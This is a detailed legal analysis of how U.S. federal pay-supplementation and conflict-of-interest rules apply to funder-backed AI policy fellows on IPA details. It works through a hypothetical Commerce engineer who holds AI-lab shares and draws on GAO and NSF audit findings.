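The Federation of American Scientists' model agreement, under which an outside organization pays a fellow with a federal appointment, probably depends on the exception for service without compensation. If the agency paid even a small part of the salary, the exception would no longer apply, and the outside money could become illegal. The IPA avoids this problem because it lets the agency and the outside organization share the cost. An agency also needs legal authority to accept unpaid work.

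The company exception has little practical use now. Partnership for Public Service's *Ethics Guardrails for Talent Exchanges* lists the program the exception was written for as inactive. Other exchanges rely on their own statutes. The Department of Veterans Affairs treats company participants as contractors, to whom section 209 does not ordinarily apply. A nonprofit with an IPA agreement can ask the government to cover a participant's salary, which companies on several of the other exchanges cannot do.

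Another exception covers benefit plans. If the engineer still belongs to a pension or health plan at L, her former employer, she can stay in it while she works at Commerce.

### Bonuses, moving costs and other extras

Fellowships often provide money beyond a salary. Horizon offers $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington, according to Binghamton University. Section 209 can still apply to a payment that is called a "stipend" or, according to the trial judge in the Project on Government Oversight case, paid all at once.

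N can give the engineer the same annual raise or bonus as its other staff, since this is part of her ordinary pay. A bonus for finishing a federal project or getting a policy adopted is much riskier, because it would reward her for a government result and give N the kind of influence the ban is meant to prevent. N could argue that the IPA permits such a bonus, since the act does not define an employer's "pay". Commerce cannot give her a federal cash award, because OPM allows detailees only letters of appreciation or commendation.

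OPM lets the agency and the nonprofit split the fellow's relocation costs. The agency may pay either limited moving expenses or a daily allowance at the new location, but not both, and the fellow must repay the money if she leaves early without a good reason. Section 209 has an exception for relocation payments, but it covers only exchange or fellowship programs created by statute or executive order, so N's program would not qualify. N would have to make the payment under the IPA agreement, or it could pay before the detail begins, when the fellow is not yet a federal employee.

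**Training.** Chapter 41 of title 5 allows tax-exempt organizations to contribute to a federal employee's training, and section 209 permits this. But the IPA does not apply chapter 41 to detailees, so N should treat a training stipend as part of her employment and list it in the agreement.

**Retreats and travel.** The gift rules in the Standards of Conduct let an employee accept meals, lodging and travel that come with an outside job, as long as nobody offered or improved them because of her government position. This covers an ordinary staff retreat at N, but probably not a weekend where donors pay for access to N's people in government.

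F is not the engineer's employer, so this exception does not cover a trip F pays for. An employee generally may not accept gifts offered because of her position, or gifts from anyone who does business with her agency or whose interests her work could affect. The main exception for small gifts allows $20 per occasion and $50 a year from one source, and excludes cash. If the trip is official business, Commerce can pay for it. Under 31 U.S.C. 1353, agencies can also let outside sources pay for travel to meetings after checking for conflicts, so F should make any offer to Commerce and not to the engineer.

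**Writing and speaking.** If Commerce assigns the engineer a report and a magazine pays her for it, the fee is outside pay for government work and section 209 applies. The Standards also generally forbid outside pay for teaching, speaking or writing that "relates to" her official duties, even in her own time. The Department of Energy's *Summary Standards of Conduct Provisions and Conflict-of-Interest Laws for IPA Assignees* repeats this rule for people on assignment there and requires written approval before they take any outside job. If a fellowship expects its fellows to write about their placements, as TechCongress's did, part of the salary the nonprofit pays might count as payment for the writing. The agency ethics official should settle this before the fellow signs.

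### The engineer's salary under three agreements

N pays the engineer $185,000, and F provides 40% of N's money. The table shows who would bear the cost if Commerce reimbursed none, half or all of her salary. The last column assumes that N spends each funder's money in proportion to what that funder gave.

| Agreement | N pays the engineer | Commerce repays N | Cost left to N | F's share of that cost |
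|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reimbursement | $185,000 | $0 | $185,000 | $74,000 |
| Half | $185,000 | $92,500 | $92,500 | $37,000 |
| Full | $185,000 | $185,000 | $0 | $0 |

All three agreements are lawful, and the engineer receives the same amount under each. With full reimbursement, none of F's money goes toward her salary, but N remains her employer and can still end the placement. How much Commerce repays can also affect whether she is banned from contacting the agency for one year after she leaves, according to *24 Op. O.L.C. 94* (2000).

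Even under the first agreement, if Commerce assigned her to an established position with a minimum salary of $195,000, it would have to make up the $10,000 difference. It would owe no supplement if her duties were created just for the assignment. OPM lets the agency pay the supplement to the fellow or through the nonprofit, but not in advance or as a lump sum.

### A direct payment from the foundation

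Suppose that F sends the engineer $20,000 with a letter thanking her for her work testing models at Commerce. This payment is illegal, even though F already covers $74,000 of her salary indirectly under the agreement, without reimbursement. The IPA lets N pay her because N is her employer and has signed an agreement with Commerce, while F is neither her employer nor a party to the agreement. The letter also shows that F intended the money as payment for her work at Commerce.

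F and the engineer could each face prosecution or a civil penalty. The D.C. Circuit put the maximum civil penalty at the greater of $50,000 or the amount of the payment, so each could owe up to $50,000 for a $20,000 check.

F might argue that section 209 does not apply to the engineer because Commerce pays nothing toward her salary, so she serves "without compensation". The wording gives this argument some support, but the IPA applies section 209 to detailees without distinguishing between reimbursed and unreimbursed ones. F's reading would also let any donor or company pay a fellow whose agency did not. The argument would be weaker still if Commerce reimbursed half or all of her salary.

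F could instead call the money an award. The gift rules allow genuine awards for public service, but a cash award needs the agency ethics official's written approval and must belong to an established program of recognition. The giver must also have no interests that the employee's work could substantially affect. A one-time check from a foundation whose main donor owns part of L would be hard to approve.

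Sending the money through N would help only if N itself decided how to use it. N may raise the engineer's salary to $205,000 under its normal pay policy, and Commerce would then amend the agreement. If F gave N $20,000 on condition that N pass it to her, a prosecutor could treat F as the true payer, since section 209 covers anyone who "in any way supplements" an employee's salary.

### Records of a proper agreement

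OPM expects the written agreement to state the salary, the division of costs, the method of reimbursement, and who pays for travel and relocation. Commerce must record a significant change in salary as a modification to the agreement, but not a routine annual raise. Its files should include N's certification and proof of the engineer's 90 days in a career position, because the legality of her pay depends on both.

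A careful agency would add three documents that are not on OPM's list of minimum contents:

- a list of every bonus, stipend and allowance, with the payer and the rule that permits it
- signed statements from N and the engineer that nobody else is paying for her federal work
- the agency ethics official's written advice on any outside travel, award or writing fee.

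## Screening for financial conflicts

Section 208 of title 18 makes it a crime for a fellow in a federal agency to work on a matter that she knows could make or lose money for herself, her close family or her employer. It treats the finances of a detailee's nonprofit as her own but does not cover the foundations and donors that fund it. A fellow may therefore have to avoid working on a small grant to her nonprofit, yet be free under section 208 to work on a large one to its main funder.

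Violations of section 208 carry the same penalties as unlawful outside pay, but prosecutors seldom use the section. TRAC, a research service that counts federal cases, lists two prosecutions for fiscal year 2026 alongside the statute's text, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). In practice, section 208 limits the tasks an agency can give most fellows.

The ban in section 208 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* applies when an employee participates "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which she knows that she or someone else the statute lists has a financial interest. OGE's regulations add that the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on that interest. An agency ethics official can check any task against these conditions, and if any is missing, section 208 does not apply.

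### Is the work a particular matter?

OGE gives examples to distinguish particular matters from broad policy in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). A rule that applies only to meat-packing companies is a particular matter. So is a regulation that carries out one part of a broad health care reform by limiting drug prices, because it focuses on pharmaceutical companies. The reform proposal itself is not a particular matter, nor is a safety rule for every employer in the country.

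An AI policy can narrow while a fellow is working on it. An office might begin with a general plan for safe AI, which any fellow could help write, and later turn one paragraph into testing requirements for the few companies that train the largest models. A fellow with shares in one of those companies would then have to leave the project. An agency that checks for conflicts only on a fellow's first day could miss this.

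The regulations distinguish matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract, grant or investigation, from matters "of general applicability", such as a rule for a whole class of companies. Section 208 applies to both, but some exemptions are more generous for matters of general applicability.

### Does she take part personally and substantially?

An employee participates personally in a matter if she is directly involved or actively supervises a subordinate who is. Her participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it does not decide the outcome. Advice or a recommendation can be enough. A single approval at a critical step may be substantial even when a long series of minor contacts is not.

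In one of OGE's examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of stock in a company that her agency is investigating. She may still tell the investigators how many people they are allowed to hire, because that is a side issue in the investigation. By the same reasoning, the engineer at Commerce could order office equipment for the team that tests L's models, but she could not design the tests, interpret the results or comment on the draft report.

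### Is the effect direct and predictable?

An effect is direct if there is a close causal link between the government's action and the gain or loss, and predictable if the possibility is real and not speculative. The size of the gain or loss does not matter, so even a contract worth very little to L would be a problem for someone who owns L's shares.

Other ties to a former employer may not disqualify an employee. OGE describes an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency who will receive a fixed pension of $500 a month from a large waste company. Under Section 208, he may check whether the company obeys the agency's rules, because nothing suggests that his work will affect its ability or willingness to pay him. The Commerce engineer could make the same argument if she had a fixed pension from L, though a young AI company might be less likely than a large waste firm to survive an unfavorable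 government decision. Her shares are different because their value depends on L's prospects.

Two more of OGE's examples resemble the problem of funders. In both, a company pays a university to help develop a kidney dialysis device, and a researcher at the university advises the government part-time. The researcher may advise on the company's unrelated heart device, because the advice will not affect the university's contract. Advising on the dialysis device would create a conflict, because the contract requires the university to do more testing if the government's advisers raise problems. A company's payments to an employer thus create a conflict when the government's decision changes what the employer receives or has to spend, not in every matter that affects the company.

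### Whose interest counts?

Section 208 covers the fellow's own financial interests and those of:

- her spouse and minor children
- her general partners in a business
- any organization she serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee
- anyone with whom she is negotiating for a future job or has an arrangement for one.

The law imputes the interests of everyone on this list to her, meaning it treats those interests as her own. The list does not include parents, adult children, friends, former employers or funders.

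The list covers only people and organizations with a direct tie to the employee. If her husband works for a consulting firm, his salary counts but the firm's profits do not. Similarly, N's finances count because N employs the engineer, but F's do not, because F is tied to N rather than to her. F's donor is one step further away, and L, in which the donor holds a stake, is further still, so their finances do not count either.

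N is on the list for two reasons. A detailee remains N's employee throughout the assignment, as Robert Cusick, then OGE's director, reminded agencies (Cusick (2006), in *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*). N has also presumably promised to take her back, which is an arrangement for future employment. A fellow who resigned from N to take a federal appointment would no longer be its employee, but N's interests would still count if it had promised her a job afterward.

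Stopping at the employer makes good practical sense, because people need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids, and a professor on detail cannot be expected to know what each of her university's thousands of donors owns. That reason is weaker for a small nonprofit that gets 40% of its money from one foundation. An engineer from such a nonprofit can easily find out who the funder is, and the funder's views may matter more to her career than a business partner's investments, which the law does count.

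A funder's interests can still become the fellow's in several ways:

Suppose F promised N another $1 million if Commerce adopted a testing rule. The rule would then directly affect N's finances, and section 208 would bar the engineer from working on it if she knew about the promise. Without such a promise, a rule that made F's donor richer might lead to larger gifts to F and then to N, but that chain is too speculative for section 208 to apply.

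If the donor gave N shares in L, N would have its own interest in L's success. OGE exempts some publicly traded investments held by charities, but L's shares are private.

F's interests would count as the engineer's own if she joined F's board, took a part-time job there, or began negotiating with F for a job.

If F ran the fellowship and employed the engineer directly, the law would impute F's finances to her, including any shares F owned in L, but still not the donor's personal stake. Moving a fellowship from a foundation to a separate nonprofit therefore removes the foundation's finances from the conflict check, even if the foundation keeps paying for the fellowship.

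### Four matters at Commerce

The table shows how section 208 applies to four tasks the engineer's office might give her, assuming she has no waiver and N owns no part of L.

| Matter | While she owns shares in L | After she sells them |
|---|---|---|
| A Commerce grant to N | No | No |
| A Commerce contract with L | No | Yes |
| A testing rule for all frontier developers | No | Yes |
| A grant program for which F is eligible | Yes, unless N would also benefit | Yes, unless N would also benefit |

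The engineer may not review N's grant application, recommend it or advise colleagues on it. She should also take no part in scoring rival applications, since N gains if they lose. In a similar example from Cusick, a university employee on detail supervises a federal research project and sees that it needs more work. The employee may not suggest her own university for the job. The engineer should likewise not represent Commerce in negotiating how much of her salary it repays to N.

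Section 208 bars her from working on the contract with L while she holds her $30,000 of shares. Once she sells them, it no longer does, even though the contract could enrich the donor whose money helps pay her salary.

A testing rule for frontier developers, the few companies that build the most advanced AI models, is a particular matter. L would have to pay for the tests and might have to delay its products. The rule would affect N only if N had a financial stake of its own, such as from selling testing services.

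Section 208 allows the engineer to help design the program open to F and even to recommend F for an award. Commerce should check whether F's application names N as a partner that would receive some of the money, because she would then have a conflict through N. If it does not, only the impartiality rule might require her to step aside, and that rule has no criminal penalty.

### The shares in L

OGE exempts small shareholdings only in "publicly traded" securities, which for company shares means that they are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission and trade on a stock exchange. Employees of private AI companies can sometimes sell their shares to private investors, but this does not make the shares publicly traded. Even $500 of L's shares would therefore keep the engineer from working on a contract with L. The regulatory definition of a security also does not mention stock options,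 which technology companies often grant to staff, so an exemption may not cover a fellow's options.

The limits for publicly traded shares depend on the matter:

| Type of matter | Most that the employee may own |
|---|---|
| The company is a party, as in a contract or investigation | $15,000 in all the parties together |
| The matter has specific parties, and the company is affected but is not one of them | $25,000 in all affected companies together |
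| A rule or other matter of general applicability | $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them |

Each limit includes shares owned by the employee's spouse and minor children. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the first limit from $5,000 to $15,000. The Code of Federal Regulations still had that figure in 2026, so inflation has made the limit considerably stricter. The rules for mutual funds are more generous. An employee can own any amount of a diversified fund, and up to $50,000 in funds that concentrate on one sector, such as technology.

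If L listed on a stock exchange and the engineer's shares were still worth $30,000, she would exceed all three limits. She could sell $5,000 of them and work on the testing rule, or sell $15,000 and work on L's contract as well. If a rise in the share price put her over a limit again, she would have to stop work on the affected matter as soon as she knew. OGE suggests giving a broker a standing order to sell the excess. She may not be able to sell at first, because newly listed companies often bar early shareholders from selling for several months.

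### Recusal

The engineer can recuse herself at no cost and without anyone's permission. She only has to tell the person who assigns her work that she has a conflict. The regulations do not usually require a written statement, but an agency ethics official or supervisor can ask for one. Telling coworkers also helps, since they may otherwise send her drafts or invite her to meetings.

The disadvantage is that she cannot test L's models or help write rules for frontier developers while she owns L's shares. She may also have to avoid some decisions about L's competitors, because a decision to keep a rival's product off the market, for example, could directly benefit L. Someone hired to test frontier models might have little left to do, so Commerce should consider this before it signs her agreement.

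### Waivers

A waiver lets an employee work on a matter despite a financial conflict. Under the U.S. Code, she must first describe the matter and fully disclose her interest to the official responsible for her appointment. That official must then decide in writing that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of her services. She needs the waiver before she starts the work, because it cannot excuse a past violation. Anyone may ask the agency for a copy, though it can remove information exempt from public release.

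Agencies disagree about waivers for detailees. According to Cusick, some have allowed detailees to manage federal grants that involved their home institutions, as long as the grants had nothing to do with their own past or future work there. Others refused because they believed detailees' main loyalty was to their home institutions, which made the conflict hard to call insubstantial. He advised agencies to consult OGE.

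The stricter view is more persuasive for a grant to N, which pays the engineer's entire salary. A narrow waiver for her shares is easier to defend. Commerce might let her give technical advice on the rule that covers all frontier developers but bar her from working on L's contract or the tests of L's models. The decision would depend partly on whether $30,000 is a large share of her wealth.

### Selling the shares

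Selling the shares ends the conflict they cause. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, because the seller has to find a buyer and often needs the company's consent. She may also owe tax on the gain.

Federal employees who have to sell an investment because of a conflict can ask OGE for a certificate of divestiture, which lets them postpone capital gains tax if they put the proceeds into permitted investments, such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds. They must obtain the certificate before they sell.

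Detailees cannot get a certificate of divestiture because the IPA does not apply the law on certificates to them. Cusick reports that the House passed a version of the 2001 defense bill that would have made detailees eligible, but Congress removed the provision before the bill became law. Detailees therefore became required to disclose their investments but did not get the tax relief that makes selling them easier.

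Suppose the engineer's shares cost her $2,000 when she worked at L. Her gain would be $28,000, and at a federal rate of 15% she would owe $4,200 soon after the sale. An engineer with an IPA appointment could postpone that tax. The postponed tax would be much larger for an early employee with millions of dollars in shares, who might prefer an appointment for this reason, though she would then have to live on a government salary.

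### The exemption for universities

University staff on leave have an exemption that fellows from nonprofits lack. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Miscellaneous exemptions* (2014) allows employees on a leave of absence from an institution of higher education to work on matters of general applicability that affect it, as long as the effect on it is not special or distinct from the effect on others of its kind. A professor on leave could therefore help design a research program open to all universities, but not if only two or three, including her own, had the equipment to compete. The exemption also would not allow her to review her university's own application, and it would not apply if she still worked there part-time.

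N is not an institution of higher education, so the engineer cannot use the exemption even if she is on full leave. She could not help design a Commerce program that paid nonprofits to train AI specialists if N was likely to apply, although a professor could work on a similar program for universities. The risk does not seem greater in her case, particularly if hundreds of nonprofits could apply.

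Commerce cannot extend the exemption to nonprofits through its own regulation. In 1989, Congress moved the power to write such exemptions from individual agencies to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), as OGE explained when it issued its rules (OGE 1996). Unless OGE extends the exemption, Commerce can only consider a waiver for each fellow.

### Laboratory staff at Homeland Security

Audits of IPA assignments show how these rules can fail in practice, although the main audits concern research agencies, not AI fellowships. *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined the Department of Homeland Security's science directorate. Sixteen managers led the directorate's research portfolios, each on a subject such as biological threats. Seven of them were on IPA assignments, including five from the Energy Department's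 national laboratories. In fiscal year 2004, the directorate committed $761 million to research and development projects, including about $175 million (23%) to the national laboratories.

GAO could not tell whether any of the managers had broken section 208, because the directorate had no minutes or other records of who helped decide where projects went, and the managers gave differing accounts. One took part in all of a team's discussions about which office should run a project, a choice that influenced whether the money went to laboratories or private companies. Another joined only when the rest of the team could not agree. A third reported stepping aside from decisions about the manager's own laboratory, but had "facilitated" the meetings where colleagues made them. Facilitating those meetings is hard to reconcile with recusal, because someone who runs a meeting can influence the decision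 without voting.

All of these managers had signed the usual statement that someone had reviewed the conflict-of-interest laws with them. But the directorate had no process to screen for personal conflicts when it brought them in. It introduced one in June 2005, during GAO's review.

GAO made five recommendations and eventually closed them all as implemented. In the summer of 2006, the directorate reviewed every IPA assignment to make sure nobody helped set requirements for work their own institution might perform. It also trained its IPA staff and wrote a guide to the program. It considered waivers for the seven managers but decided they were "clearly not appropriate", because each manager's interest in the sending institution was a substantial part of their wealth.

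The evidence for these fixes is weaker than their "implemented" status implies. GAO relied on emails from the department for several of them. It also closed its recommendation to finish defining how the directorate chose projects, although the department had not shown that this work was finished.

### Rotators at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) relies heavily on university researchers, whom it calls rotators, to help decide which research to fund. Most come under the IPA. In *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (Lerner 2015), NSF's inspector general described how the agency handled one rotator's conflicts. Before the rotator arrived in March 2012, NSF's ethics official assured her university that it could still apply for grants, as long as she did not review its proposals. But nobody wrote a plan for keeping those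 proposals away from her.

The rotator had often signed letters of support for other researchers' proposals while at her university. She and her supervisor agreed that colleagues should handle proposals with such letters, but she later reviewed several of them herself. She recommended funding for a proposal from researchers she had recently worked with, which included a letter she had written. She put off the required ethics course until the last day of the year and took a less detailed online version. Her financial disclosure form was due in April 2012, but she had still not filed it in late February 2013, and the first version she sent was blank.

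NSF also mishandled its check of the affected awards. Managers asked the rotator's supervisor, who had defended her, to arrange an independent review. Before receiving the reviewer's assessment, he reported that the reviewer had found no bias. But the reviewer saw little justification for one award and was worried about bias in its favor. NSF did not renew the rotator's assignment, and the supervisor retired after the agency proposed to dismiss him. The case involved one rotator in one division, so it does not show how common such failures were.

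A later audit by the NSF Office of Inspector General, *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017), covered the whole agency. In December 2016, NSF's science directorates had 171 rotators on IPA assignments, including the heads of five of the seven directorates. NSF had set up computer warnings about past grants for all but one of its current rotators, but staff could click past them. When the auditors asked three rotators to try, all three opened files on awards with which they had a conflict. One, a division director, could read the confidential reviews of her own proposal.

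Auditors found that rotators missed the deadline for 57 of 233 disclosure forms in 2015 and 11 of 194 in 2016. However, NSF had not developed the penalties for late filing that it had promised after the 2015 report. It also declined to change the computer system, because it judged the risk very low and the cost higher than the benefit. The inspector general replied that NSF could instead make sure, without new software, that nobody received a file with which they had a conflict.

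For its next audit, the NSF Office of Inspector General sampled 25 of the 150 new IPA agreements that began in 2018 and 2019. Its *Audit of NSF's Vetting Process for Individuals Assigned* (2023) describes an executive who worked at one institution but came to NSF through another, which had given the executive an unpaid position solely to make the assignment possible. Both the executive and the second institution falsely reported that the position paid a salary of $250,000. Federal prosecutors declined the case.

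The executive was ineligible for the program, and the arrangement could also mislead an ethics official checking for conflicts. An official who relied on the agreement would look for grants to the institution it named and might overlook grants to the one where the executive had actually worked. NSF has since written a formal procedure for hiring at that level. It also reviews each candidate's history of NSF awards and proposals before making a final offer. The Department of Energy goes further in one respect by requiring people coming on IPA assignments to file a financial disclosure report before it approves their agreements.

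The latest review, the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025), found that in October 2024 people on IPA assignments held 27 of NSF's 279 supervisory positions and directly managed 197 of its 2,002 employees. They rated and rewarded staff, which OPM does not allow. OPM had warned that this would create a significant conflict of interest, and in September 2024 it told NSF directly to stop. In August 2025, NSF agreed to the inspector general's recommendation to move the assignees out of those positions promptly, but it had not yet done so.

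Recusal is also harder for a supervisor. If she hands a grant that poses a conflict for her to a subordinate and then directs how he handles it, she is still participating personally under section 208. Even if she gives no direction, he may guess what she wants and act on it because she rates his work.

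## Deciding whether a tie to a funder requires stepping aside

A fellow employed by a nonprofit that depends on one foundation can usually work on matters that involve the foundation. Section 208 does not attribute the foundation's financial interests to her, and the impartiality rule in the Standards of Conduct names the nonprofit but not its donors. The rule applies to a donor only through a general clause, which has no effect unless somebody knows who the donor is.

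The rule is section 2635.502 of title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Office of Government Ethics amended it in 2024, and the agency's *Personal and business relationships* (2025) gives the current wording. The same text was still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulation, also titled *Personal and business relationships*. Older guidance cites the general clause as paragraph (a)(2), but it is now (a)(3).

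### How the rule works

The main part of the rule applies to particular matters that involve specific parties, such as a contract, a grant or an investigation. The employee must know that someone with whom she has a covered relationship is a party to the matter or represents a party. (Another part applies when such a matter is likely to affect the finances of someone in her household.) She has a covered relationship with:

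- anyone with whom she has or seeks a business, contractual or other financial relationship, apart from routine purchases
- members of her household, and relatives to whom she is close
- anyone for whom her spouse, parent or child works or is trying to work
- anyone she has served within the past year as an officer, director, trustee, general partner, agent, attorney, consultant, contractor or employee
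- an organization, other than a political party, in which she is an active participant, for example as a spokesperson or committee chair.

This list of covered relationships is longer than the list in section 208, which does not mention contractors. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says its Impact Fellows are usually contractors and only rarely employees. Section 208 does not impute FAS's financial interests to a fellow who is genuinely a contractor, but the fellow still has a covered relationship with FAS.

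A covered relationship disqualifies an employee only if she also concludes that a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question her impartiality. Her reputation for honesty is irrelevant to that decision. In one of the Office of Government Ethics' examples, a Defense Department employee tests aircraft electronics made by a contractor whose human resources department has just hired the employee's adult child. The employee may continue testing because the child's job is unrelated to the electronics.

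If a reasonable person would have doubts, she should stay out of the matter unless the agency authorizes her to take part. An official called the agency designee makes that decision by weighing the government's interest in her participation against the harm to public confidence. The designee may consider the nature of the relationship, the financial effect on the other person, how much discretion she would have, how sensitive the matter is, how hard it would be to give the work to someone else, and whether changing her duties would reduce the problem.

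Two of OGE's examples show how these factors work. A new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission probably cannot join an insider trading investigation of the brokerage house he has just left, but he might review one of its routine filings. A tax auditor whose child takes a job at the company under audit might be allowed to finish, because the audit is nearly complete, nobody else knows the case as well, and others will review the result.

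The designee cannot authorize anything that section 208 forbids. An authorization has to be in writing only if the employee requests it, so a fellow should always ask for a written one. Once authorized, she may not later step aside because of the same circumstances.

### Four kinds of tie to a funder

If F paid the engineer directly, even through a scholarship, she would have a covered relationship with F, since the rule covers any financial relationship that is not a routine purchase. She would then have to consider stepping aside whenever F was a party to a matter, for example if F and Commerce negotiated an agreement to fund research jointly. This would not keep her out of much work, because foundations are seldom parties to agency business. Their grantees often are, but her relationship with F would not extend to them or to a company in which F's donor had invested.

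N pays her, so her covered relationship is with N. Section 208 already keeps her out of matters that affect N's finances. The impartiality rule extends this to matters in which N has no money at stake, such as a grant dispute in which N represents a university for free. She has no covered relationship with F, however large its share of N's budget.

A foundation does not create a covered relationship with a fellow by interviewing candidates, choosing her and teaching her how agencies work. It does create one if it also pays her a stipend during the training or hires her as a consultant. A consultancy counts for a year after it ends, while a stipend counts only as long as the financial relationship lasts.

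Hoping for a later grant or job from F does not bring F under the rule until the engineer acts on that hope. Such hopes are realistic, because funders of AI policy work also support individuals. Open Philanthropy's page for its discontinued fellowship directs people who want to work on AI policy to its funding for career development and transitions. If the engineer applied to F for such a grant, she would be seeking a financial relationship, and F would then come under the rule.

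Separate rules apply if she looks for a job. According to CustomsMobile, they define employment to include any business relationship in which she would provide personal services, so a grant to write reports for F might count. While seeking work with F, she would have to stay out of particular matters that affect F's finances, even if F was not a party. The Office of Government Ethics' *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct* (2024) explains when a job search begins and ends. Sending F an unsolicited résumé starts the restriction, which ends when F turns her down or after two months without an expression of interest. Posting a résumé online for anyone to see does not start it. If N circulated her résumé, F would count as a prospective employer only once N had told her that F had received it.

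### Who employed Horizon's fellows

A change of employer can remove a funder from the list, as Horizon's history shows. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the first class in 2022. According to a footnote in its call for applicants, Open Philanthropy planned to pay some fellows directly through scholarship grants and others through a think tank or partner organization, depending mainly on what the host required.

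Horizon did not employ any of these fellows in 2022. Its tax filing for that year lists only two employees, its executive director and managing director, and no grants paid. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Horizon's team worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until Horizon could pay salaries itself.

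A fellow on a scholarship grant probably had no employer, since a scholarship does not make someone the funder's employee. If so, she could not have been detailed under the IPA, and her agency would have needed another way to bring her in, such as an unpaid appointment. A fellow paid through a partner may have been the partner's employee. Open Philanthropy's grant record does not show who paid each fellow.

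Horizon then took over the payroll. Its spending rose from $222,005 in 2022 to about $4.2 million in 2023. Horizon must be the legal employer of any fellow it details under the IPA. But it might not employ every fellow. Impala, a database of nonprofits, lists Horizon grants to the Federation of American Scientists, TechCongress and AAAS without giving their purpose. Some of this money could pay for fellows whom those organizations employ or engage. An agency can find out who employs a fellow by reading the fellow's contract.

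Under the impartiality rule, a fellow with a scholarship from Open Philanthropy had a covered relationship with it. That relationship could outlast the first year's money. A second year required Open Philanthropy's agreement, so a fellow who asked for one was seeking further payment. A fellow employed by Horizon has a covered relationship only with Horizon.

Horizon probably began with almost all its money from the same source that had paid the first fellows. Grantable, another database, lists gifts to Horizon of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The two gifts add up to exactly Horizon's total income for 2022, although Grantable dates the larger one to 2023.

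It is reasonable to treat the two arrangements differently, because an independent employer can set its own policies, find other donors and protect a fellow whose work displeases one of them. Levine also maintained that Open Philanthropy played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even in the first year. But formal independence protects a fellow less when one donor could close the program by declining to renew a grant.

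### The clause for other circumstances

An employee who worries that some other circumstance would call her impartiality into question should use the same process to decide whether to step aside. In OGE's example, a Defense Department employee leads tests of a jet engine, and the employee's lifelong best friend runs the division that makes and promotes it. Friendship is not a covered relationship, but the employee could reasonably conclude that people would doubt the tests.

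A funder can come under this clause. The case for applying it is strongest when the funder provides most of the nonprofit's money, chose the fellow and stands to gain from the particular decision. The case is weak when the funder is one of many and has only a general interest in AI. OGE has published no example about a funder, so agency ethics officials have to reason from the example about a best friend.

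The clause relies mainly on the employee to raise a concern. The agency designee can raise one about a covered relationship or a household member's finances without waiting for her, but the regulation does not expressly give the designee that power over other circumstances. A supervisor worried about a funder can still reassign the work. A note to the regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, confirms that supervisors may do this for appearance concerns that the impartiality rules do not cover.

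Neither the fellow nor the supervisor can act on a tie they do not know about. The engineer may know that F supports N but not that F's donor owns part of L, because private companies seldom publish their shareholders' names. Tax filings help little because the public copy of Horizon's omits its contributors' names. The databases can fill some of these gaps from the donors' own filings, but three of the four largest sources on Grantable's list are the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable. These three gave about $17.4 million in total, and all of them manage donor-advised funds, which are accounts through which people recommend gifts to charities. The donor named in the filing may therefore not be the person who chose Horizon.

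### General policy and shared beliefs

The covered relationship test doesn't apply to most AI policy work, because that work involves no specific parties. In another of OGE's examples, a Labor Department employee is helping draft a workplace safety bill that will cost her spouse's employer money. She may continue because the bill affects every employer with five or more workers. Similarly, a fellow could help write a national AI strategy that her nonprofit's main donor had promoted for years.

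The general clause covers somewhat more. In its 2024 amendments, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) confirmed that the clause can apply to particular matters of general applicability, such as a rule for the few companies that train the largest models. It does not apply to broad policy. OGE declined a request for an example of how the clause applies to general rules, so agencies have little guidance.

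This limit makes sense because agencies hire people with experience and opinions, and almost everyone who understands AI has worked for, studied with or taken money from somebody with a position on it. But it also makes the ethics rule weakest where a funder with policy goals has the most to gain, because a foundation that wants stricter AI regulation will usually care more about a general rule than about one company's contract.

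Sharing a funder's outlook does not create a covered relationship. According to a note at the end of the regulation, it should not be read to mean that employees should step aside because of their political, religious or moral views. The engineer may work on catastrophic risks even if she and F both believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. She may also pay dues or donate to a group that holds this belief without becoming an active participant in it. If she directed the group's activities or spoke for it, she would be an active participant and might have to stay out of a matter in which the group was a party.

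Some funders choose fellows partly for their outlook, which makes a fellow's beliefs hard to separate from the funder's money. The agency should base its decision on the financial tie, because disqualifying fellows for their opinions would impose a political test, and the next administration could impose the opposite one.

### The engineer's two assignments

Suppose Commerce asks the engineer to test L's newest model under a voluntary agreement with L. The test involves a specific party, L. While she owns L's shares, section 208 bars her from working on the test, and the designee cannot authorize her to do so under the impartiality rule.

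Selling the shares would not be enough if she had left L recently. Suppose she left on February 28, joined N the next day and began at Commerce on May 30. She would still have a covered relationship with L until the end of the following February, about nine months into her 12-month placement. A reasonable person would doubt a safety test by someone who had just worked for the developer, so Commerce should not authorize her to design the test or interpret the results. It might let her answer factual questions about how L's systems work if nobody else could. She should also avoid a test that ranks a competitor's model against L's, since OGE's examples treat a decision on a competitor's bid as raising the same problem.

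Payments from L could lengthen this period. A separate rule disqualifies an employee for two years from matters in which a former employer is a party if that employer gave her an extraordinary payment worth more than $10,000 before she entered government. Since 2024, a company can no longer avoid this rule by adopting a written policy that favors people who leave for government, such as one that lets them keep stock they would otherwise forfeit.

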